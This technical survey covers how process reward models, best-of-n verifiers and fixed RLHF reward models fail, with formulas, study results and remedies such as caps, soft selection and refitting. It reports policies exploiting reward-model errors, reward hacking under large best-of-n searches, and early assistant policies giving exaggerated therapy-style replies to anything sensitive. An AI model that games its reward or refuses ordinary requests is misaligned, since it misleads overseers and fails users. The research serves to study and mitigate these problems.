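Measuring progress means comparing a step with the situation before it. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two possible next steps. The paper starts from an imbalance in PRM800K, where 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. A critic trained to classify steps one at a time (pointwise training) can do well on such data by accepting too many steps. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps.

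False acceptances are more harmful than false rejections in most uses. A search can often find another correct step after rejecting one, but it may build on a wrong step that it accepts. False acceptances also limit how well best-of-n can perform, however many solutions it samples.

The team's method, PRISM, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of steps, one correct and one incorrect, that follow the same partial solution. PRM800K yields about 26,000 such pairs. PRISM creates more by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong next step, such as writing down the roots of an equation before simplifying it. The critic trains on the resulting total of about 220,000 pairs in order of difficulty.

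| Critic | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Pairwise loss, original pairs only | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Pointwise loss, with added steps | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The added steps helped little when training used the pointwise loss, so the form of the training seems to matter. Ordering the pairs by difficulty had only a small effect on the original pairs. PRISM rejects three times as many correct steps as the original critic. A stricter threshold alone would also move the two error rates in these directions, but Agrawal and colleagues varied the threshold and found that PRISM offered a better tradeoff between them.

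The pairwise loss suits choosing between next steps from the same point. It suits other uses less well because it leaves an arbitrary offset for every partial solution, as preference training does for every prompt. These offsets don't cancel in best-of-n and policy training, which combine scores from different points in different solutions, though the critic's earlier pointwise training probably keeps the scores roughly comparable. The added pairs also change what a low score means, because a later step can be mathematically correct and still count as wrong if it comes too soon. PRISM might therefore penalize a solver that validly skips ahead.

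PRISM still improved results in search, including with a solver from a different model family. In policy training with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing the Qwen critic with PRISM raised accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2% to 42.5% and on a 500-problem competition set from 14.2% to 15.8%. Accuracy on olympiad problems fell from 5.0% to 4.0%.

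## Verifiers that pick the best of many answers

A verifier that picks among finished answers scores complete answers sampled from the policy, as it did in training. But training gives every answer equal weight, whereas best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring one. When there are many candidates, that answer comes from the very top of the score range, which contains a tiny share of the training examples.

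### An early turning point

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to solve problems from GSM8K, a dataset they introduced in the same paper. The fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the team labeled each one by whether its final answer was correct. They trained a second GPT-3 model, the verifier, to predict this label. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system picked the one the verifier scored highest. With 6-billion-parameter models for both jobs, this method did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution.

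Accuracy rose with the number of solutions sampled per problem up to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier." These are ordinary samples that the verifier badly overrates, not solutions designed to fool it.

This explanation is inferred from the shape of the curve, but it fits another of the team's results. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The team takes this as a sign that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics, which a wrong solution can also satisfy.

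### How the number of candidates changes the query

Let $u$ be the share of the policy's ordinary answers to a prompt that score below a given answer. For a random answer, every value of $u$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The highest-scoring of $n$ candidates falls below a given value of $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Its own value of $u$ therefore has density $nu^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as $n$ grows. The chance that it is in the top 1% of ordinary answers is $1-0.99^n$, or 47% for 64 candidates.

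Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this density to express the average true reward of the winner:

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

Here $Q(u)$ is the average true reward of answers at position $u$ in a verifier's ranking. Suppose the share of correct answers rises steadily from 30% at the bottom of the ranking to 90% at the 99th percentile, but only 20% of the answers in the top 1% are correct.

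| Candidates | Chance that the winner is from the top 1% | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 4 | 4% | 76% |
| 8 | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 15% | 77% |
| 64 | 47% | 56% |
| 256 | 92% | 25% |

This verifier is very useful with eight candidates but harmful with 64. Testing how well it orders random pairs of answers would barely reveal the fault, because only 2% of pairs include an answer from the top 1%.

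Gui and colleagues also prove that adding candidates can lower the average true reward only if $Q(u)$ decreases over some range of $u$. A fault confined to the top 0.1% has little effect until $n$ approaches 1,000. A developer who tests a verifier with 32 candidates therefore learns almost nothing about how it will perform with thousands.

### When wrong answers have the wider spread

The example above assumed a bad top percentile. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes how one could arise. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ draws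 from a normal distribution is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The means matter most when there are few candidates, but as $n$ grows the standard deviations matter more, and the group with the wider spread produces the highest score.

If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the wider spread, selection first improves and then fails. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate crossover:

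$$n^*=e^{\Delta^2/(2\delta^2)}$$

Here $\Delta=\mu_c-\mu_w$ is the gap between the means and $\delta=\sigma_w-\sigma_c$ is the gap between the spreads. With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.3, the exponent is 1/0.18, or about 5.6, so the crossover is at about 259 candidates. The crossover is very sensitive to the gaps. With the same mean gap, a spread gap of 0.5 would put it at about 7 candidates, and a spread gap of 0.2 at about 270,000.

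Yano and colleagues caution that the formula gives a rough scale, not the best number of candidates. If half of all answers are correct and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, the formula gives 259 candidates, but a direct calculation puts the best accuracy, 71%, at around 16. Accuracy is still about 64% at 259 candidates and doesn't fall back to the 50% of a random answer until about 3,000.

The same model allows other patterns. If correct answers' scores have both a higher mean and a wider spread than wrong answers' scores, accuracy keeps rising as candidates are added. If they have a lower mean but a wider spread, adding candidates lowers accuracy at first and raises it later. Whether accuracy rises or falls from one candidate to two depends only on whether a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one, which pairwise tests measure.

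### When errors don't depend on quality

Gui and colleagues analyze a simpler case, in which the score equals the true reward plus an independent error. The outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose correct answers have a true reward of 1, wrong answers have a true reward of 0, and half of all answers are correct. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is correct when the errors have a scale of 1.

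| Distribution of errors | Score of 3 | Score of 10 | Score of 30 | Effect of more candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Accuracy keeps rising |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | Accuracy levels off |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 60% | 53% | Accuracy rises, then returns to that of a random answer |

A correct answer needs an error of 9 to score 10, while a wrong one needs an error of 10. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly correct. Under the Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink more slowly, the ratio is always 2.7. Under the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, the ratio is only 1.5 and approaches 1 as scores rise, so an extreme score indicates an extreme error and is almost no evidence of quality. The best number of candidates under Student's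 t is 11.

These three regimes assume that errors are equally large for good and bad answers. If errors are larger for bad answers, as in the model with two spreads, best-of-n can do worse than random selection even when the errors are normally distributed. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this case, selection failed even though the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### How often selection fails

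To measure how common such failures are, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and writing short programs. They used a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt from each of four policies, and checked whether the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were correct more often than the average answer. In six of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, all in code generation, the top four were correct less often.

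Only one of the six critics, Eurus-RM-7B, clearly lost accuracy because it had too many candidates to choose from. It did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 points by 32. Three others, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, did worse than a random choice with just two candidates and had lost 7.6 to 17.1 points by 32. Those three lost accuracy because they were bad at judging code, not because they had too many candidates.

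This helps explain why ordinary ranking accuracy predicted trouble almost as well as accuracy on the top-scored answers. The researchers compared how well each measure identified the cases where limiting $n$ would clearly help on new data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on the top answers scored 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972, a difference that could be due to chance. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without correctness labels, scored only 0.355, because the shape of the scores alone doesn't indicate whether the highest ones belong to correct answers.

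Yano and colleagues' data seem to suggest that failure is much more common. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-policy pairs, mostly in mathematics, using reward models near the top of a public benchmark. In 71% of cases, correct answers scored higher on average but wrong answers' scores varied more, which is the condition for eventual failure in their model.

That condition probably overstates the danger. On GSM8K, the wrong answers' scores had a longer tail below the average than above it for all six reward models, and a wrong answer with an unusually low score is never picked. For the four reward models with full results in the appendix, average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 candidates to 39.5% at 8,192.

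But the average does not show the problems where accuracy fell sharply. On the cases that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking, accuracy with the same Skywork model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Accuracy can also fall on tasks other than code. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a smaller reward model reached 79.3% on GSM8K at its best number of candidates and dropped to 71.5% at 512. The study of 65 pairings could not have detected a decline that begins after 32 candidates.

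*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a verifier whose errors the researchers controlled. A robot policy proposed up to 75 short movement sequences, and a physics simulator predicted their results and scored them for progress and safety. The researchers added errors to the simulator's predictions, then compared the scores with those from the accurate simulator. Over 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators and to 49.8% with the accurate one.

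Some individual tasks went much worse. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, and Khattar and colleagues picked these tasks to illustrate the problem. Their simulator is also not a learned critic. Still, the experiment shows that the same errors can do more damage when only the number of candidates increases.

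### A change of input format

Best-of-n can also fail because the critic's input is in an unfamiliar form. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems, then scored them with the Tulu-3 8B reward model. They changed only what the reward model read alongside the answers.

| Input | Ranking accuracy | Accuracy of the top 1% compared with average | Best number of candidates | Loss between there and 256 |
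|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | 5.4 points higher | 64 | 0.5 points |
| Answer only | 58.1% | 3.1 points lower | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder for the question, and answer | 69.8% | 4.9 points higher | 96 | 0.8 points |
| Question from another problem, and answer | 61.3% | 2.3 points higher | 16 | 1.0 points |

Removing the question turned the highest-scoring answers from better than average to worse than average. The reward model's not knowing the question may not explain this, because the placeholder also removed the question, and the loss after its peak was small enough to be due to chance. The loss with the wrong question was also small enough to be due to chance.

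Those two controls kept the usual chat layout, with something in the user's turn and the answer in the assistant's turn. The answer-only version changed that layout, so the unfamiliar format may have caused much of the damage. The effect also didn't appear in every test. A Skywork reward model kept improving up to 256 candidates when it read only the answers, and neither format caused a clear decline on GSM8K.

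### Smaller searches and softer choices

The simplest remedy is to cap $n$. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to check the top four answers out of 32. If those were less accurate than average, they chose the best cap on the same half and tested it on the other. Otherwise they kept all 32 candidates. This raised accuracy by 0.9 points over all 65 pairings and by 9.2 points in the six problem cases. A cap of 1 ignores the critic, which is the right choice when the critic does worse than random selection.

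Choosing a cap this way requires answers with known correctness, but Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that does not need them. After at least 32 samples, the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. It stops sampling when the other distribution is wider and the number of samples has passed the estimated crossover. With a maximum of 8,192 candidates and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the rule used 28% fewer samples and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. In the reward-hacking cases, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still far below the 15.7% reached with 32 candidates. A rule based on the crossover is likely to stop too late because accuracy can peak long before the crossover.

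A single cap on the number of samples is also crude, because the right number differs between prompts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that adjusting the number to a problem's difficulty can work better than keeping it fixed.

Instead of sampling fewer answers, a system can rely less on the very highest score. Soft best-of-n picks candidate $i$ with a probability that depends on its score $s_i$:

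$$p_i=\frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\beta s_j}}$$

A very large $\beta$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and $\beta=0$ gives a random choice. If one overrated answer scores 3 and ten good ones score 2.5, best-of-n always returns the overrated answer, but with $\beta=2$ the system returns it only 21% of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues studied this kind of hedging in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Yano and colleagues report that Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses validation data to tune its parameters for each dataset. In Gui and colleagues' comparison, a soft rule based on ranks gained 9.2 points in the six problem cases, as much as the cap did.

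The robot experiments had similar results. With 75 candidates, the best soft setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%, from 47.8% to 52.2% and from 44.5% to 45.8% for three types of simulator error. The best $\beta$ was different for each type. Two of these results are above the 49.8% that ordinary best-of-n reached with the accurate simulator. The difference may be noise, but the score could also be an imperfect guide even when the simulator is accurate, because it covers only the next five control steps.

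Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the weights on progress and safety. In one group of tasks involving people, this raised the rate of safe completion with 75 candidates from 70% to 86%. It hardly helped across all the held-out tasks with the same simulator error, and it made results worse with a different simulator error.

Caps, soft selection and new weights all use the same scores, so they can't be used to tell which high scores are wrong. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that discarded every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The highest-scoring remaining action was still unsafe in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 decisions with 75 candidates.

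Voting adds some information that the verifier's scores lack, which is how many candidates agree. Cobbe and colleagues took a majority vote among the solutions with the highest verifier scores. Including the top three to five worked best with 100 solutions, and including about the top 30 worked best with 3,200. A wrong solution that the verifier overrates then wins only if other high-scoring solutions reach the same answer. But voting requires answers that a program can compare and a policy that doesn't usually make the same mistake.

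### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic methods lower the chance of choosing an answer when its score seems unreliable. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues limit how far the distribution of chosen answers can move from the policy's own. Yu and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that one, report that the method's accuracy doesn't fall as $n$ grows. But it struggles to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$, because it treats unusually good answers the same as other unusual answers.

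*Best-of-Tails* (2026), by Hsu, Lei and Chen, adjusts how pessimistic the selection is. According to Gui and colleagues, the method estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and selects more pessimistically when the tail is heavy. It needs no correctness labels. Yano and colleagues' model suggests a weakness, since a heavy tail is harmless if most of the answers in it are correct. Gui and colleagues got poor results using the spread of the top scores, which suggests the same weakness, but that measure is much simpler, and they could not run Best-of-Tails on their data.

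Yu and colleagues penalize each answer separately, with a method they call caution. They train a small network $P$ on the policy's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features $T$. The prediction tends to be accurate for typical answers and poor for unusual ones, so they subtract the error from the score:

$$r_{\text{caution}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

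The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The network $P$ was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems.

| Test | Reward model, best $n$ | Reward model, 512 candidates | Penalty alone, 512 candidates | Both, 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
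| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

Caution greatly reduced the damage at 512 candidates. On the two harder tests, though, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model, so much of the benefit came from ignoring bad scores. A well-chosen cap on the plain reward model would also have beaten the combination on both tests, but a developer would need labeled answers to find that cap.

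Formatting may explain part of the gain. In the paper's main example, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong, and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place and favored a short, correct answer in the right format. The gain also depends on what $P$ learns to predict. At the best setting for GSM8K, with 512 candidates, accuracy was 81.0% when $P$ predicted the reward model's features and 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network. Larger versions of $P$ predicted the features more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

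### Training on the policy's own successes and failures

A developer can also retrain the critic on the choices it will face. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, began with a critic for image captions that had learned to prefer real captions to altered ones, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. When the critic picked the best of 16 captions from a policy, its picks were no better than the policy's greedy output. The policy's mistakes evidently differed from the artificial ones.

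Li and colleagues then sampled answers from the policy and labeled them with automatic checks. For captions, the check was CHAIR, which looks for objects that a caption mentions but the picture doesn't contain. They paired successes with failures for the same prompt and retrained the critic on 3,462 such pairs, most of them from question-answering tasks. With the retrained critic, the rate of invented objects was 5.1 points lower than in the policy's greedy output, and 4.1 points lower on a captioning set left out of training. The retrained critic did worse on a standard benchmark of preference pairs, so retraining had made it better suited to this policy but less suited to judging other models' answers.

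The method also worked for image generation. An image chosen at random from 12 passed an automatic check of the prompt's requirements 76.5% of the time. Using a critic trained on 3,000 pairs of the generator's own successes and failures to choose the image raised the pass rate by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3). Critics trained on images made from altered prompts raised it by 2.5 points.

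Both answers in each training pair have to come from the policy. When Li and colleagues trained a critic to prefer human captions to the policy's captions, it picked captions with more invented objects in every best-of-n test. The critic had probably learned to recognize human style, which doesn't help when every candidate comes from the same model.

The gains on captions are hard to interpret because CHAIR both labeled the training data and measured the result. The captions mention fewer absent objects, but they may not be more accurate or informative in general. On question answering, the retrained critic was no better at selecting answers than one of the earlier critics.

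The experiments used pools of only 12 to 16 candidates, so they also provide little evidence about much larger pools. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on the policy's own correct and incorrect solutions, but its accuracy still fell when it chose among more than 400 candidates. Training on the policy's samples gives the critic the right distribution of inputs, but it doesn't reproduce the effect of selecting the highest-scoring answer from a large pool. To reproduce both, a developer could run large searches and add the wrong answers that the critic ranks first to its training data. The retrained critic would then rank different wrong answers first, so the developer would need to repeat the search to find them.

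## Reward models held fixed while the policy changes

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, while reinforcement learning updates it, usually with the reward model held fixed. The reward model was trained on comparisons between an early policy's answers. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, so the policy starts to produce answers that were rare in those comparisons. The reward model scores these too, and those scores change the policy further. After many updates, the reward model may be scoring text quite unlike anything its labelers read.

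One reason to hold the reward model fixed is that doing so gives the policy a stationary objective, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains.

### Unfamiliar answers and exploited errors

Drift makes a reward model less accurate because the policy's answers as a whole no longer resemble the reward model's training data. If a policy moves from 100-word answers to 400-word ones, a reward model trained only on comparisons of short answers may score some long ones too high and others too low. This could happen even if the policy changed for a reason unrelated to the reward model, such as fine-tuning on new documents.

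Exploitation is more selective, and it happens only when the policy trains on the score. If the reward model overrates answers that begin by praising the question, training reinforces those answers and they become more common, even if the rest of the policy's output still resembles the reward model's training data. This can happen even when the policy has no information about how the reward model works.

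*D2PO* (2024) measured how a fixed reward model's accuracy changes as the policy trains. It took pairs of answers from the current policy and checked how often the reward model ranked them in the same order as a "gold" reward. In most settings, agreement fell during training, at some points to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Some of that decline may occur because a well-trained policy's answers are harder to tell apart, rather than because the critic is outdated. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested a reward model on three kinds of answers. Its accuracy was 74% on answers from mostly early models, 70% on answers selected by rejection sampling, and 67% on answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model had been trained on all three kinds, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain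 the drop.

The Anthropic team also ran an experiment that helps separate exploitation from drift. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on the first model's scores and evaluated it with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model scored the policy lower than the first did. According to Lambert, the scores diverged at about 150,000 training samples.

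Both reward models were trained on the same kind of answers, so drift should have affected them about equally. The gap suggests that the policy exploited errors specific to the reward model it was trained on. The gap probably understates the problem because it doesn't include errors both models share. Larger reward models were more robust.

A reward model can still be useful on unfamiliar answers. Nearly all of Anthropic's comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models, yet policies less than a fiftieth of that size improved when trained on scores from the resulting reward models, though their training was less stable. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that accuracy falls as inputs move away from the training data. It also found that reward models were well calibrated on responses very different from their training data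 but overconfident on responses just outside it, which a policy probably produces first during training.

### The overoptimization law

Tracking the true reward throughout a training run would take a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing human labelers with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on a small model's scores and used the gold model to track the policy's progress.

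The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fit the gold score well:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain over the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $d$ measures how far the policy has moved. The constant $a$ sets the size of the early gains, and $b$ sets how quickly they shrink. The derivative, $a-b\log d-b$, is zero at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where the gain peaks at $bd$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the peak is at $d=e$, or about 2.7, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 7.4.

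| KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.12 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | -1.51 |

By a KL divergence of 54.6, the gain has fallen back to zero. The peak is very sensitive to $b$, and lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 20 and raises the gain there to 1.79. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ was about the same for all sizes. The policy's size mattered less, since the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for the smaller one.

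Gao and colleagues attribute the $b$ term mostly to answers moving outside the reward model's training distribution. They didn't expect their policies to manipulate the reward model deliberately, because the policies weren't capable enough, and they warn that the law may not hold for models that are. The law also fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as direct preference optimization and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The same formula fit those win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

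The 2022 experiments found that more comparisons helped but gave no clear rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

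Increasing the KL budget therefore helps only up to about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, it risks overoptimizing the reward model. Because the limit grows logarithmically, doubling $M$ raises it by only 0.7 nats.

They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain followed the predicted curve closely, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. The data clearly rule out gains proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest reward model, though, $\log M$ fit almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

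These tests used best-of-n and reweighted existing samples to imitate reinforcement learning, instead of training policies. All the comparisons came from the original policy, so the law describes how much a fixed source of data can improve a policy. It does not show how much new comparisons from the improved policy would add.

### Collecting new comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the current policy's answers. Anthropic's team called its version iterated online RLHF. They trained the best policy they could, used it to collect new comparisons, and mixed these with the old ones. They then trained a new reward model on the combined data, used it to train a new policy, and repeated the process. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they collected answers from several saved versions at once.

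A controlled comparison supports this approach. The team trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of early answers, and another on the same number of comparisons split equally among early answers, rejection-sampling answers and answers from trained policies. They then used each reward model to train a policy with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture. Extra data can't explain this result, but a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, so some of the benefit may come from comparing better answers in general, whichever policy wrote them.

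Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit of retraining. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain becomes

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the gain at $d=2.7$ from 1.36 to 3.24. This assumes $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and the distances add up. The prediction can't hold for very large $k$, because the formula would then give unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds. Under the formula, more rounds also don't reduce the errors behind the $a$ term, which include ordinary noise in the scores.

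New comparisons help only if they cover the answers that the policy should learn to write. Anthropic collected harmlessness data by asking crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model saw few examples of an excellent reply to a dangerous request. Early policies learned to give the same exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside it. More labels of the same kind would have added few examples of excellent replies. The team planned to ask workers for the best response instead.

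Meta collected its preference data for *Llama 2* (2023) in batches and held out 1,000 comparisons from each as a test set. The answers in these test sets came from Llama 2-Chat, the model Meta was training. Holding out part of every batch is useful because a test set from early in a project can't show whether a reward model has lost accuracy on the latest answers.

*D2PO* tracked the accuracy of a reward model that was updated during policy training. Its accuracy on the current policy's answers did not degrade as a fixed reward model's did. It also often remained more accurate than the policy's implicit reward, the preference ranking calculated from the probabilities of a policy trained with direct preference optimization. The policy could therefore still learn from the updated reward model.

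### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels take money and time to collect. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, tries to update the reward model using only the original comparisons.

Even unlimited comparisons of the old policy's answers may not produce the right reward model for the new policy. A reward model has limited capacity and can't match people's preferences everywhere, so training finds the best compromise for the answers that appear most often in the training data.

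Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only learn a single rule, "longer is better" or "shorter is better". If 95% of the old policy's answers are under 200 words, it learns that longer is better. A million more comparisons from the same policy would not change this. Once the policy mostly writes answers over 200 words, "shorter is better" becomes the better rule. A reward model that could represent both preferences would not have this problem, given enough data.

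Importance weighting changes which comparisons count most. Each pair gets a weight equal to how much more probable it is under the current policy $\pi_i$ than under the old policy $\pi_1$:

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}$$

Training then minimizes the usual Bradley-Terry loss multiplied by $w$. On average, this weighted loss equals the loss on the current policy's own pairs, so with enough data, minimizing it gives the best reward model for that policy. This requires no new answers or labels, because both policies can compute the probability of any existing answer.

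A few pairs can end up with almost all the weight. Suppose the current policy writes long answers 95% of the time instead of 5%, but the distributions within long answers and within short answers haven't changed. A pair of long answers then has a weight of $(0.95/0.05)^2=361$. Only about 25 of 10,000 old comparisons are between two long answers, but those 25 have 90% of the total weight. A few mistaken labels among them could reverse what the reward model learns.

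Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. Since such bounds typically shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, ten times the weight requires about a hundred times the data to keep the same bound. Real weights can be far more extreme than in the example, because the probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens. At a KL divergence of 7.4, the current policy's answers are typically about 1,600 times as probable under it as under the old policy. The old data will contain few such answers, and reweighting cannot add the missing ones.

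The method worked in a small demonstration with a two-dimensional action and a reward model with four hidden units. Ordinary training stalled as the reward model lost accuracy near the new policy. Refitting the reward model with importance weights restored its accuracy there, and the policy was close to optimal after three rounds.

The language experiments used a summarization task and a chatbot task. The team retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the original labels and compared the final answers with reference answers.

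| Policy and task | Win rate, fixed reward model | Win rate, reward model refitted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The top row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. The gains were large for summaries and small for the chatbot. In a separate test, where GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the data and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Refitting also adds little training time, which rose from 549 to 653 minutes in one timing test.

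It is much less clear that the importance weights caused these gains. To keep the weights from becoming too noisy, the language experiments used them raised to the power of 0.001. This turns a weight of 361 into 1.006 and a weight of a billion into 1.02, so the refitted reward models learned from the old comparisons with almost the same emphasis as before. Exponents as high as 0.03, which flatten the weights less, didn't improve the results.

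In the control described earlier, changing only the KL penalty raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% in a single run. Adding the refitted reward models brought it to 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the new penalty. Some of the rest may come from switching to a freshly trained reward model, whose accidental errors differ from those the policy has learned to exploit. A control that refitted the reward model with equal weights would help test this.

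*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses instead of reweighting old ones. In a test of whether the policy correctly complied with or refused requests, it learned faster than with a fixed reward model. Unlike importance weighting, this approach can use responses that never appeared in the original data.

### Limits of the KL penalty

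The standard remedy for these problems is the KL penalty, which Lambert describes as still the most common form of regularization in RLHF in 2026. How much it helps depends on its strength. In 2022, Anthropic multiplied the KL divergence by only 0.001, so a divergence of 100 lowered the policy's reward by just 0.1 points. The team suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. They warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings. Lambert gives a more favorable account, in which a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence but may require more training steps.

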